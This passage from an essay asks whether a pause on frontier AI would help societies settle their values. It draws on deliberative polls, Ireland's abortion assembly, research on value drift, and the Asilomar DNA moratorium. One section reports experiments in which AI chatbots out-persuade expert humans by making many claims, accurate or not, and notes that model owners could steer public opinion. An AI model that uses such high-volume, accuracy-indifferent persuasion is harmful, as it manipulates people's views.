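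They also argue that the return to old opinions doesn't matter much for public consultation, because a government wants to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable when the government must decide that month. But Ord's test requires a consensus that lasts a thousand years, and most of the opinions formed in Dallas did not last through ten months of ordinary politics.

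### Deliberative polls on AI

Several recent deliberative polls have been about AI. In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) and Meta brought together 319 Americans online to discuss AI glasses, which can record what the wearer sees. An automated moderator managed the small groups, and experts answered participants' questions.

Participants learned a good deal of vocabulary but much less about how the technology works. The share who could identify a correct description of frontier AI rose from 51% before the event to 79% afterwards, and the share who knew what it means for a language model to "hallucinate" rose from 38% to 55%. Knowledge of how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%. The share who knew what kind of data language models use did not change significantly, going from 12% to 13%.

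Some policy opinions changed too. Support for letting users alone decide when the glasses record rose from 73% to 86%. Opposition to letting the glasses themselves decide rose from 55% to 73%, but support for it fell by only about two percentage points. The share with no opinion fell by nine points and the share in the middle by six. So most of the change came from people forming an opinion, and few seem to have switched sides. This is useful, since most people have never thought about such questions, but it is weaker evidence of persuasion than the headline figure suggests.

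The published results compare participants with a control group only before the event, and they include no later follow-up. Meta also sells AI glasses, and although an independent advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, the agenda mainly covered how people should use such products and barely addressed whether companies should make them.

Two other polls, both reported by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, had a similar focus. In *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, in a forum with six companies. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were open to riskier ones, such as handling money, if the user had to approve the final step. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions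 about jobs, housing and health care. These events show that ordinary people can discuss AI policy usefully, but they were not designed to test whether a weekend of discussion would change anyone's view of what the technology is ultimately for.

### Ireland's abortion assembly and referendum

Abortion is much closer to a conflict of basic values, because people disagree about the moral status of a fetus and how to weigh it against a woman's control of her own body. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017. Its members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. They then voted on the Eighth Amendment, which gave a fetus the same constitutional right to life as the pregnant woman.

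In the assembly, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it was, and 64% voted to make abortion available for any reason. Of those who supported this, the largest group preferred a 12-week limit. In the May 2018 referendum, 66.4% of voters agreed to replace the amendment with a clause allowing parliament to regulate abortion. Parliament then legalised abortion on request up to 12 weeks.

The 64% and the 66.4% come from votes on different questions, though they are often cited together as proof that the assembly predicted the country's opinion. On the constitutional change itself, the assembly's majority was about 20 points larger than the electorate's. The two figures are more comparable on access to abortion, because the government had already published its plan for a 12-week limit and voters knew what a Yes vote would probably lead to.

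The assembly's votes also don't show how many members changed their minds, let alone their values, because measuring change requires a record of where members started. In the referendum, a third of voters still voted No after all the discussion, and about three quarters of voters told an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ that they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably did more to persuade politicians that change was safe than to persuade the public that it was right.

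The change in Irish opinion over the longer term is more impressive, and organised deliberation came only at the very end of it. In 1983, 66.9% of voters chose to put the Eighth Amendment into the constitution, and 35 years later almost the same share voted to remove it. Much of the electorate was new, because anyone who had voted in 1983 was at least 52 by 2018. In between, the Catholic Church had lost much of its authority after a series of abuse scandals, and the death in 2012 of Savita Halappanavar, who had been refused an abortion during a miscarriage, had shaken many people.

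### When discussion makes people more extreme

Discussion can also drive groups apart. In 2005, Cass Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade recruited mostly liberal people from Boulder, Colorado, and mostly conservative people from Colorado Springs. In small groups with others from their own city, participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were generally more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and people within each group agreed with each other more.

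Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation. Fishkin and colleagues describe the two causes he identifies, one of which is an unbalanced pool of arguments. Suppose six people who favour an AI pause each know two arguments for it and one against, and no two people know the same argument. Once they have shared them all, each person knows twelve arguments for a pause and six against, so the surplus in favour has grown from one to six. This happens even though everything they said was true and they all listened politely.

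The other cause is social comparison. People like their opinions to compare well with the rest of the group's, so when they find out that others hold the shared view more strongly, they shift further towards it. Those with doubts may keep quiet, which makes the group look more united than it is and puts more pressure on anyone else who has doubts.

Deliberative polls try to counter both. Random assignment mixes people with different opinions, and the briefing materials and expert panels supply arguments that a group might otherwise lack. Moderators hide their views, groups never take a show of hands, and participants record their conclusions privately. These precautions may help even when everybody starts on the same side. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä put like-minded people together but gave them facilitators, balanced information and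 rules of discussion. The groups did not become more extreme, as Sunstein's law predicts they would, and people who had begun with negative views of immigration became more accepting.

The Colorado groups suggest that agreement alone is a poor test of a long reflection. Members of each group converged, but groups in different cities reached opposite conclusions. A community that spent twenty years of a pause together could become just as united for the same reasons, especially if its members had volunteered because they already shared an outlook. Agreement would mean more between groups that had worked separately and started from different views.

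### Do experts do better?

Philosophers have discussed values for a very long time without reaching agreement. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. The table shows the shares who accepted or leaned towards the three main theories of right and wrong. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best results, consequentialists judge acts by their results, and virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do.

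| Theory | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 32.1% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 30.6% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 37.0% |

All three shares rose, but the 2020 survey let philosophers endorse several theories at once, whereas the 2009 survey counted such answers as "other". The later survey also covered a wider range of departments, so the figures can't show how many philosophers switched from one theory to another. Still, no theory had a majority in either year, and there is no sign that eleven years of professional work brought the field close to a majority view.

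Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. In 2020, about 82% thought first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances, and about 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. They were divided on eating animals, with 48% accepting an omnivorous diet and about 45% favouring a vegetarian or vegan one. It is encouraging that people with different theories can reach the same verdict, but academic philosophers also tend to have similar politics, which may explain much of the agreement.

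Philosophers can make progress even while they disagree. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, define progress as philosophers as a whole coming to know more philosophical truths, or getting closer to knowing them. Finding a better question or exposing a bad argument would count. They expect AI tools to speed this up by finding relevant literature, testing whether arguments are valid, and showing how a claim in one area affects another. Many such tools would remain available during a frontier AI pause. But a society waiting to make a decision needs to know which conclusion to act on, and it may not learn that from understanding the disagreement better.

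There is also some doubt about how reliable expert moral judgement is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers resist two well-known biases. One is the order effect, in which people judge a case differently depending on which case they saw before it. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the person can save the five only by pushing somebody in front of the trolley. People who consider pushing first tend to judge the diversion more harshly.

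A framing effect occurs when the wording of a question changes how people answer it. Suppose a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when it is described as "200 people will be saved", and the gamble when the certain option is described as "400 people will die", although both descriptions refer to the same outcome.

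In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which moral cases were presented influenced philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's, and could even affect which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In 2015, they found that philosophers were no less prone to order and framing effects than other academics, even if they said they specialised in the issues or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects either.

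The short wait made this a weak test of reflection. In real philosophical work, people write drafts, hear objections and return to a problem over years, and colleagues can point out that two descriptions are equivalent. These experiments are a good reason to distrust a philosopher's immediate reaction to a case and a weaker reason to distrust what a whole field concludes after a long argument, though many such arguments start from immediate reactions.

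### Is there one answer to find?

More time would help most if careful people tend to end up with the same values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely. They look for convergence that is widespread, accurate and motivational, meaning that most people reach the same moral view, the view is correct, and they care enough to act on it. If each of these had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

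One condition can be met without the rest. Even if moral questions have correct answers that anyone can discover, some people might discover them and still prefer to look after themselves and their families. If there are no such answers, reflection may only help people work out what follows from their own starting points, which differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn against reading too much into present agreement. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and safety, but these are useful for almost any purpose. People who agree that everyone should escape poverty may disagree completely about what to do once everyone has.

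The essay is a significant retreat from MacAskill's 2018 hope of convergence. It weakens one of the main reasons for a very long reflection, but not the argument for finding out what people disagree about before anyone commits the whole future to one answer.

Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises a more basic doubt, based on the work of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can conflict, so no society could realise all of them fully. Stocker uses Athens and Sparta as examples. Athens offered broad citizenship and personal liberty, while Sparta offered discipline and a shared life of military service. Both had real attractions, but no city could have been fully both. He adds that two thousand years of effort have not reconciled the classical ideal of the state with Christian morality.

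People might agree on a minimum, such as treating others as they would like to be treated. Stocker replies that adults teach this to five-year-olds, whereas a long reflection is supposed to find the best way to organise a civilisation. If there are several best ways, each with its own losses, thoughtful people could disagree without anyone having made a mistake, and extra centuries of reflection would not bring them to agree.

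Berlin's claim may be wrong, and long disagreement is poor evidence for it, because people can disagree for centuries even about questions that have answers. But nobody can rule the claim out in advance, so a plan for reflection needs to define what would count as success if people never agree.

### Compromise and grave errors

MacAskill and Moorhouse's alternative is trade between people who still disagree. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes two groups who might both want to avoid an AI disaster but disagree about what should come after. One thinks a great future has to remain recognisably human, while the other thinks it has to be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. He thinks they may be able to make a deal. If the first group cares mainly about its own part of the universe, it could keep the Earth and its surroundings while the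 second built something new far away, and each would get nearly everything it wanted.

This works when people want different things or are easily satisfied. It works badly if the first group believes that replacing humans is wrong wherever it happens, because distance would then make no difference. A group could also threaten to create something that others find horrifying, such as a great many suffering minds, unless they gave it what it wanted. A reader in the same thread, summarising *Convergence and Compromise*, notes that such threats could destroy most of the value that trade would otherwise secure.

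Compromise can also leave out the people with most at stake. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire, it paid the slave owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. The deal probably made abolition easier to pass. It reconciled the interests of those with power in Parliament, but it was not a fair settlement between everyone's values.

A reflection could instead aim to rule out grave errors, which demands much less than finding the best future. Athens and Sparta both depended on forced labour, and people could come to see that as monstrous without deciding which city had the better constitution. Berlin's argument is also less damaging to this aim, since he never thought every way of life was acceptable. The reader in the discussion thread similarly compares society to a ship, and would rather improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters than steer for one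 perfect island it will probably miss. During a pause, that might mean building institutions that are good at noticing moral mistakes, and leaving the final goal open.

People still find it hard to agree on what the grave errors are. Many people on each side of the Irish referendum thought the other side was defending one. Philosophers are almost evenly split on eating animals, which is either a harmless habit or among the worst things people do. But people can be cautious about making one side's answer permanent without settling the dispute. They could agree, for instance, not to farm animals on other planets while a large and thoughtful minority believes it would be an atrocity. It is hard to decide how large a minority must be to block a plan, because almost any plan horrifies somebody.

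### From a weekend to several decades

These studies support only limited conclusions about a pause lasting decades. The American deliberative polls lasted days, and the Irish assembly spent five weekends on abortion. The PhilPapers surveys are eleven years apart, but they compare two different groups of philosophers. Panel studies follow the same people for much longer, but through ordinary life rather than organised deliberation. No experiment has kept a random sample of the public deliberating together for ten years.

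Longer deliberation might have deeper effects. A person who changes her mind about refugees in a weekend can change it back after going home to the same friends and news programmes. If she met the same varied group every month for years, the group could become part of her social life and give her new views some support. She would also have time to question her values as well as apply them. But the group could equally develop its own orthodoxy. Even a fair and open group would gradually stop resembling the public it came from, because its members would know far more than other people. That might make their conclusions better, but also harder for others to accept.

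The law lasted in Ireland, and after the referendum it would hardly have mattered if the assembly members' views had faded as quickly as those of the participants in Dallas. This suggests that a society could get lasting results from short deliberation by making decisions while the arguments are fresh. That is probably the right approach for a reversible policy, such as a rule about AI in schools. Irish voters could undo in 2018 what an earlier electorate had decided in 1983, but people who acted on a weekend's conclusions about superintelligence might not be able to reverse their decision.

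## How could values drift while AI is paused?

If a weekend's conclusions are too weak a basis for an irreversible decision, people will have to reflect for longer. But over a longer period, their values will also drift, meaning that they will change through causes other than good reasons. Enough value drift could lead the people who end a pause to make a worse decision than the people who began it would have made.

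### How drift differs from moral progress

Moral progress can look just like drift from the outside. For example, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) reports that over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Almost everyone now calls this change progress, but the figures don't show whether good reasons caused it.

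Judging a change in values by its result can lead to a different verdict than judging it by its cause. If machines made it easier to give up slavery, as one of Dai's readers suggested, then some people turned against it partly because they no longer needed it. That change was still a great improvement, even if a moral argument didn't cause it. People can also reach a terrible conclusion by following careful arguments.

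Judging by results requires a standard of what is better, and most people use their own values. That makes almost any history look like progress. Suppose a society's values changed at random for two hundred years. People at the end would notice that recent generations agreed with them more than distant ones did, and conclude that morality had been improving. They would conclude this wherever the values had ended up.

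Judging changes in values by their causes also requires a standard, because people disagree about what counts as a good reason. A man who drops his opposition to gay marriage after a colleague comes out may have learned something about gay people, or he may just like his colleague. Lukas Gloor raises a similar problem for any arrangement that gives people a long time to reflect on their values. The arrangement itself changes how they think, and somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable.

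A rough test is whether people would keep a new view after learning how they acquired it. The man probably would, but a woman who learned that a chatbot had changed her mind with invented statistics would probably reconsider. The test is much less reliable for slow change, since people whose standards of good reasoning have drifted along with their values will approve of both changes.

### Generational replacement

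Public opinion can change a lot even if almost nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different views grow up. Kiley and Vaisey tested how often American adults change their minds for good. They used General Social Survey panels in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If a person has changed her mind for good, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled view and wavers around it, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

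Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for about 40% of the 183 questions. For most questions, they estimate that less than 1% of people changed their answer for good over two years. One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference, about 18 people, as the evidence of lasting change. A more generous count, which assumes that only the waverers split evenly, gives 37 people, still only 1.6% of the sample.

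Gay rights were an exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed some lasting change, in years when leading politicians were also changing their positions. On some other subjects, such as whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed any lasting change.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), Vaisey and Kiley applied a different statistical method to the same questions, treating each panel separately. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of 536 cases, lasting change did in 16%, and the rest were unclear. Lasting change was the better explanation in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and keeping a gun at home. Vaisey and Kiley conclude that lasting changes in attitude are rare and seem confined to major public events. A global halt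 to frontier AI, or a disaster that led to one, might be such an event, so adults could change their minds more than usual as a pause began.

Four years is also a short time. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch argues that longer surveys have found changes after major life transitions, and that a good model has to allow for both early imprinting and later change. Kiley's later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, partly reconciles the two views. It covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, and finds that change within individuals is common but generally small.

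How much generational replacement changes values during a pause depends almost entirely on the pause's length. If adult life runs from 18 to 80 and the population is stable, about 1.6% of adults are new each year. The table shows how far opinion would move under these assumptions if the newcomers were 20 percentage points more likely to hold a view than the people they replaced.

| Length of pause | Share of adults replaced | Change in public opinion |
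|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| Two years | 3.2% | 0.6 points |
| Twenty years | 32% | 6.5 points |
| 62 years | 100% | 20 points |

The whole adult population would turn over about eight times during a five-century reflection. Even in a twenty-year pause, whoever ran the schools might influence people's values at the end more than whoever ran the citizens' assemblies. That could be good or bad, but it gives governments an obvious opportunity to produce the conclusion they want.

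Differences in birth rates shift values more slowly. Children born during a two-year pause will be too young to vote when it ends, but over generations the effect can be large. Ultra-Orthodox women in Israel have more than six children on average, about three times as many as secular Jewish women. The ultra-Orthodox made up about 14% of Israel's population in 2024, and the national statistics office has projected that they will make up about a third by 2065.

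Such projections assume that children keep their parents' way of life and go on having large families, but many don't. In Iran, the average number of children per woman fell from more than six in the mid-1980s to about two by 2000. Where birth rates do change a society's values, though, the change is a clear case of drift, because having more children doesn't make a group's moral views more likely to be right.

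### Hanson's "cultural drift"

Robin Hanson thinks modern culture is already drifting dangerously, with or without a pause. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his 2024 talk, sets out his reasoning. Competition between species does more to produce useful traits than competition within a species, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. Competition between cultures has become much weaker in the past couple of centuries because there are far fewer of them, and famine and war destroy them less often.

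Hanson describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single culture shared by the world's elites. A peasant village that adopted a ruinous custom might disappear while its neighbours survived, but if the whole world adopts one, there are no neighbours to take over. Technology also changes living conditions quickly, and people admire activists who campaign for cultural changes that have little to do with survival. Hanson thinks the main selection pressure left is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

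A simple model shows why this matters more for a long reflection than for a pause. If a culture's values take one random step of size 1 each year and nothing pulls them back, their typical distance from the starting point after *n* years is √*n*. Now suppose that selection removes 1% of the accumulated distance each year. The rate is invented, but it represents a force that would take about a century to remove most of any existing distance.

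| Time | Typical distance without selection | Typical distance with weak selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 500 years | 22.4 | 7.1 |

Selection this slow makes little difference over twenty years, so losing it does little harm. Over five centuries, selection reduces the drift by about two thirds. If Hanson is right, a long reflection would need something to replace selection, but a pause of normal length would not.

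The most serious objection to Hanson's argument is that adaptive customs need not be good. Conquest and slavery helped many societies grow. Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want their descendants to achieve anything have to care whether those descendants will exist. This is a good reason to avoid customs that would end a society, but not to prefer whichever customs spread fastest. Ideas can also survive if other people's descendants find them persuasive.

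One of Hanson's readers thought the process looked more like a contest between two kinds of selection than like drift, with ideas that spread easily from person to person displacing ideas that help the whole group. If so, the changes would have a direction, and the random steps in the table would be the wrong model. Another reader thought that people were mostly replacing irrational norms with rational ones, because a richer and safer society no longer needs the old norms. This reader would call the change progress rather than drift, and we can't tell from birth rates whether this reader or Hanson is right.

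In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson argues that values drift more when people inherit only very general goals from their culture and work out the details for themselves, as modern people increasingly do. For example, they are less willing to follow a ritual unless they can see how it serves some deeper purpose. A long reflection would take this trend about as far as it can go, since its participants would question even the deepest purposes. A new theory of ultimate value may never have been tested in practice, as old customs have been to some extent.

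### Would a pause make people think worse?

Some critics think that stopping change would itself distort people's values. Hanson expects people to get so used to a static world that many would come to see it as ideal. They would then use values formed during the reflection to decide whether to end it. A commenter replied that most of human history was much more static than the last few centuries, so people seem well adapted to such a world. That makes Hanson's prediction more believable, because people would easily come to prefer a static world.

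A critic on the EA Forum worries that a long reflection would become a great stagnation. The critic argues that people think more accurately when their mistakes have consequences. Armies that misunderstand the world lose wars, and firms that misunderstand their customers lose money. Engineering also raises the status of careful reasoning, which philosophers can then use. Without these pressures, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable to believe, made believers look admirable or stigmatised people who rejected them. The critic thinks this has already happened more in universities, where scholars' careers depend on their colleagues' opinions, than in business.

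Ending economic growth could also change politics. One group could then get richer only by making another poorer, so people would put more effort into political manoeuvring. Moral arguments are useful for this, but people who use them this way have already decided that their own side deserves to win, so a society that stopped growing in order to think about morality might produce mostly propaganda.

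The argument about politics is the stronger of the two. Success in war or business tests beliefs about weapons and customers, but it is a poor test of moral beliefs, since slave traders made good profits. The critic's historical example is also weak. Japan largely closed itself to foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s, and the critic knows of no great advance that resulted. But the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out a theory of determinants there by 1683, and in 1804 the surgeon Hanaoka Seishū operated on a patient under general anaesthetic, four decades before surgeons in Europe or America did so publicly.

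The critic concedes that a long reflection might not require an end to growth. Ord doesn't call for one, and an AI pause would require even less. If the world economy kept growing by 3% a year, it would be 6% larger after two years and 81% larger after twenty. Growth might be slower than with more advanced AI, but that wouldn't make politics zero-sum. Wars, elections and bankruptcies would also continue.

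The argument does apply to research on AI safety. Researchers could still test their ideas on existing models, but they couldn't find out whether a method works on much more capable ones. After ten years, a theory about superintelligence might be popular because influential people liked it, with no experiment to show that it was wrong. A pause that allowed small, closely supervised experiments would reduce this problem but would be somewhat less safe.

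Gloor adds that very dedicated altruists often build their lives around a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. A long reflection assumes that people have already dealt with the worst problems, so fewer participants would build their lives this way, and their values might develop differently. This could make people more impartial, or it could leave them unable to understand why anyone would sacrifice a great deal for strangers. Gloor regards the change as neither good nor bad in itself.

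A pause would mostly avoid this effect because it would fall far short of existential security. People would still have wars, pandemics, poverty and factory farms to be desperate about. Hanson's prediction needs more adjustment, because people might get used to living without stronger AI but wouldn't get used to a static world. After twenty years, about a third of adults would have grown up under the pause, and many of them might want to keep the pause simply because it was familiar. Others might have become so dependent on existing AI that they wanted more of it. Nobody has evidence on which effect would be larger.

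### Persuasion by existing AI

The AI systems that would stay in use during most pauses are already very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, first released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

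The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group shifted people's views compared with the control group.

| Persuaders | Effect | AI's lead over them |
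|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it, studying how much each of their old conversations had changed people's views, and seeing what the AI would have said in their place.

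The debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers slowed it down and made it write messages as short as theirs. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Slowing it down cut the number of factual claims it made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants seemed largely unable to tell them apart.

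If people are persuaded by the number of claims, whether or not they are accurate, whoever controls the AI systems can move opinion in any direction they choose. That is a problem for a reflection that is supposed to follow good reasons. Many people who changed their minds this way would fail the test of keeping a view after learning where it came from.

The effects mostly faded, however. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, originally 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The fourth experiment had asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI had raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a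 new donation. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main results.

An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after one month. Together, the two studies suggest that people drift back towards their old opinions over several months, as Kiley and Vaisey's work on settled views would predict.

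These experiments were about policies, and basic values might behave differently. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rated the immorality of acts such as promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then argued for more leniency if the first rating was above the middle of a nine-point scale, and for more strictness if it was below. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8. The low ratings, which only 26 people had given, had risen from 3.2 to 4.7.

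The design makes these results hard to interpret. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody argues with them, and the chatbot always argued for a more moderate answer. The ratings in the control condition averaged about 5.5, near the middle of the scale, so their stable average could hide the same tendency. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out. But the study is small. To show that AI conversations produce lasting moral change, a larger study would need to randomly assign the chatbot to argue for a higher or lower rating.

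A conversation with AI can also make people more reflective. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 participants in which a guided conversation with AI made people moderately more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was just as large two weeks later. So existing AI could help or harm a reflection, depending on what its operators ask it to do.

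The greatest uncertainty is how the effects of repeated conversations add up. Many people talk to AI every week, but most experiments measure the effect of a single session. If each conversation moved a person's view by a further 1.9 points, ten would move it by 19 points, but later conversations might equally add almost nothing. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data that could help answer this question. Its participants discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same AI model over four weeks, though a pause could last hundreds of times as long.

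Repetition would matter most if many systems leaned the same way. Rival campaigns with equally good AI might partly cancel each other out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a few companies decide which positions their models will argue for, and these companies could influence every campaign at once. A pause might strengthen their position by making it harder for a newcomer to overtake them with a better model.

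### Are societies' values converging?

If societies' values were converging, a pause might bring agreement without much organised effort. The best evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned representative samples in many countries since 1981. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev published an analysis of the answers to 40 questions from about 406,000 people in 76 countries. They found that national values had moved further apart.

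Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions, most sharply on those about tolerance and personal freedom. The spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, by 61% on euthanasia and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in children. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

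Rich Western countries account for most of the growing gap in values between countries. Greater wealth has gone together with more permissive values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Hong Kong and Canada both doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020, and both became more tolerant of homosexuality, yet the gap between their attitudes grew by half. Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values, so the world seems to be forming regional groups.

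The divergence may not continue. In a separate analysis of 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, Jackson and Medvedev found that the countries' values became more distinctive between the first two decades but not between the second and third. Each round of the survey also has different respondents, so it can't show how much of the change came from people changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones.

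In *World Value Drift*, Hanson calls the results "mildly good news", because they mean the rest of the world isn't simply following the West. If one culture goes badly wrong, others may be left to correct it. But he still thinks there is far too little diversity. He suspects that elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend and that other people will eventually follow them.

These findings have mixed implications for a pause. Continued divergence would make a global consensus harder to reach, and Asia and North America, home to the two governments with most control over the MIRI treaty, have been moving apart on these questions. But convergence would not have shown that anyone was right, because trade, films and foreign universities can spread values without good arguments. A Swede may see growing acceptance of homosexuality as moral progress and Pakistan as lagging behind, while a conservative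 Pakistani may think that Sweden has drifted. The survey measures the gap between their views, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

### How much would values drift without a pause?

Most of these changes would happen without a pause, so they count against one only if it makes them worse. The table compares a pause with continued AI development.

| Cause of change | During a pause | If development continued |
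|---|---|---|
| Generational replacement | About the same rate as now | The same at first, but much slower if AI ends ageing |
| Weak selection between cultures | Continues | Continues, probably with faster changes in how people live |
| Getting used to a halt | Possible over decades | None |
| Persuasion by AI | Existing models, used more widely and skilfully | Existing models as well as stronger ones |

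Getting used to a halt is the only one of these causes of drift that a pause would create. Persuasion by AI would probably be worse without a pause, since companies would keep releasing stronger models and people would have less time to develop defences. The effect of a pause on generational replacement is less clear. If advanced AI ended ageing, older generations would stop making way for younger ones. Because adults rarely change their basic attitudes, a society might then keep roughly the values it had when ageing ended, even if nobody chose to lock them in. People who lived for centuries might change more than people do now, but there is no evidence either way.

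The comparison also depends on when one makes it. In any given year, a world with a pause would probably have had less disruption from AI than a world without one. But the values that matter for lock-in are those people hold when they take the irreversible step. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five years, a twenty-year pause means that people take that step after 25 years, with twenty more years of drift and of whatever moral progress occurs.

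If drift is random, steady progress eventually outweighs it, because progress grows in proportion to time and typical drift grows only with the square root of time. Suppose that each year values improve by 0.2 units and also take a random step of size 1. After two years, the improvement is 0.4 and the typical drift is 1.4. After 25 years both are 5, and after 500 years they are 100 and 22. With these invented figures, a long reflection would mostly improve values, but the changes during a short pause would be mostly random.

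That result no longer holds if the drift has a direction. A government that shaped the school curriculum for twenty years, or a company whose models always favoured the same views, would push values steadily towards its own goal, and the effect could grow as fast as progress or faster. A longer pause would then not help progress outpace drift unless people could also limit such influence.

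## What have earlier moratoria been used for?

No society has ever halted a technology to work out what humanity values. But scientists, governments and voters have halted technologies for narrower reasons, and those pauses give some idea of how people use the time. The relevant facts about each case are what stopped, for how long, for what stated purpose, who deliberated, and what resulted.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

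By 1973, biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to put off the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it. According to an article collected by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns on genetic technology, such a self-imposed moratorium on basic research was unprecedented.

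The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent representatives, and 16 journalists attended (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The participants graded experiments by risk and set precautions for each grade. Low-risk work needed little beyond good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most public medical research in the United States, turned these conclusions into formal guidelines in June 1976.

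For a technical question, this was a very good use of a pause. The participants had a definite problem and most of the relevant experts in one place, and they were eager to get back to work. The idea of using weakened bacteria was also new, and it made later research safer.

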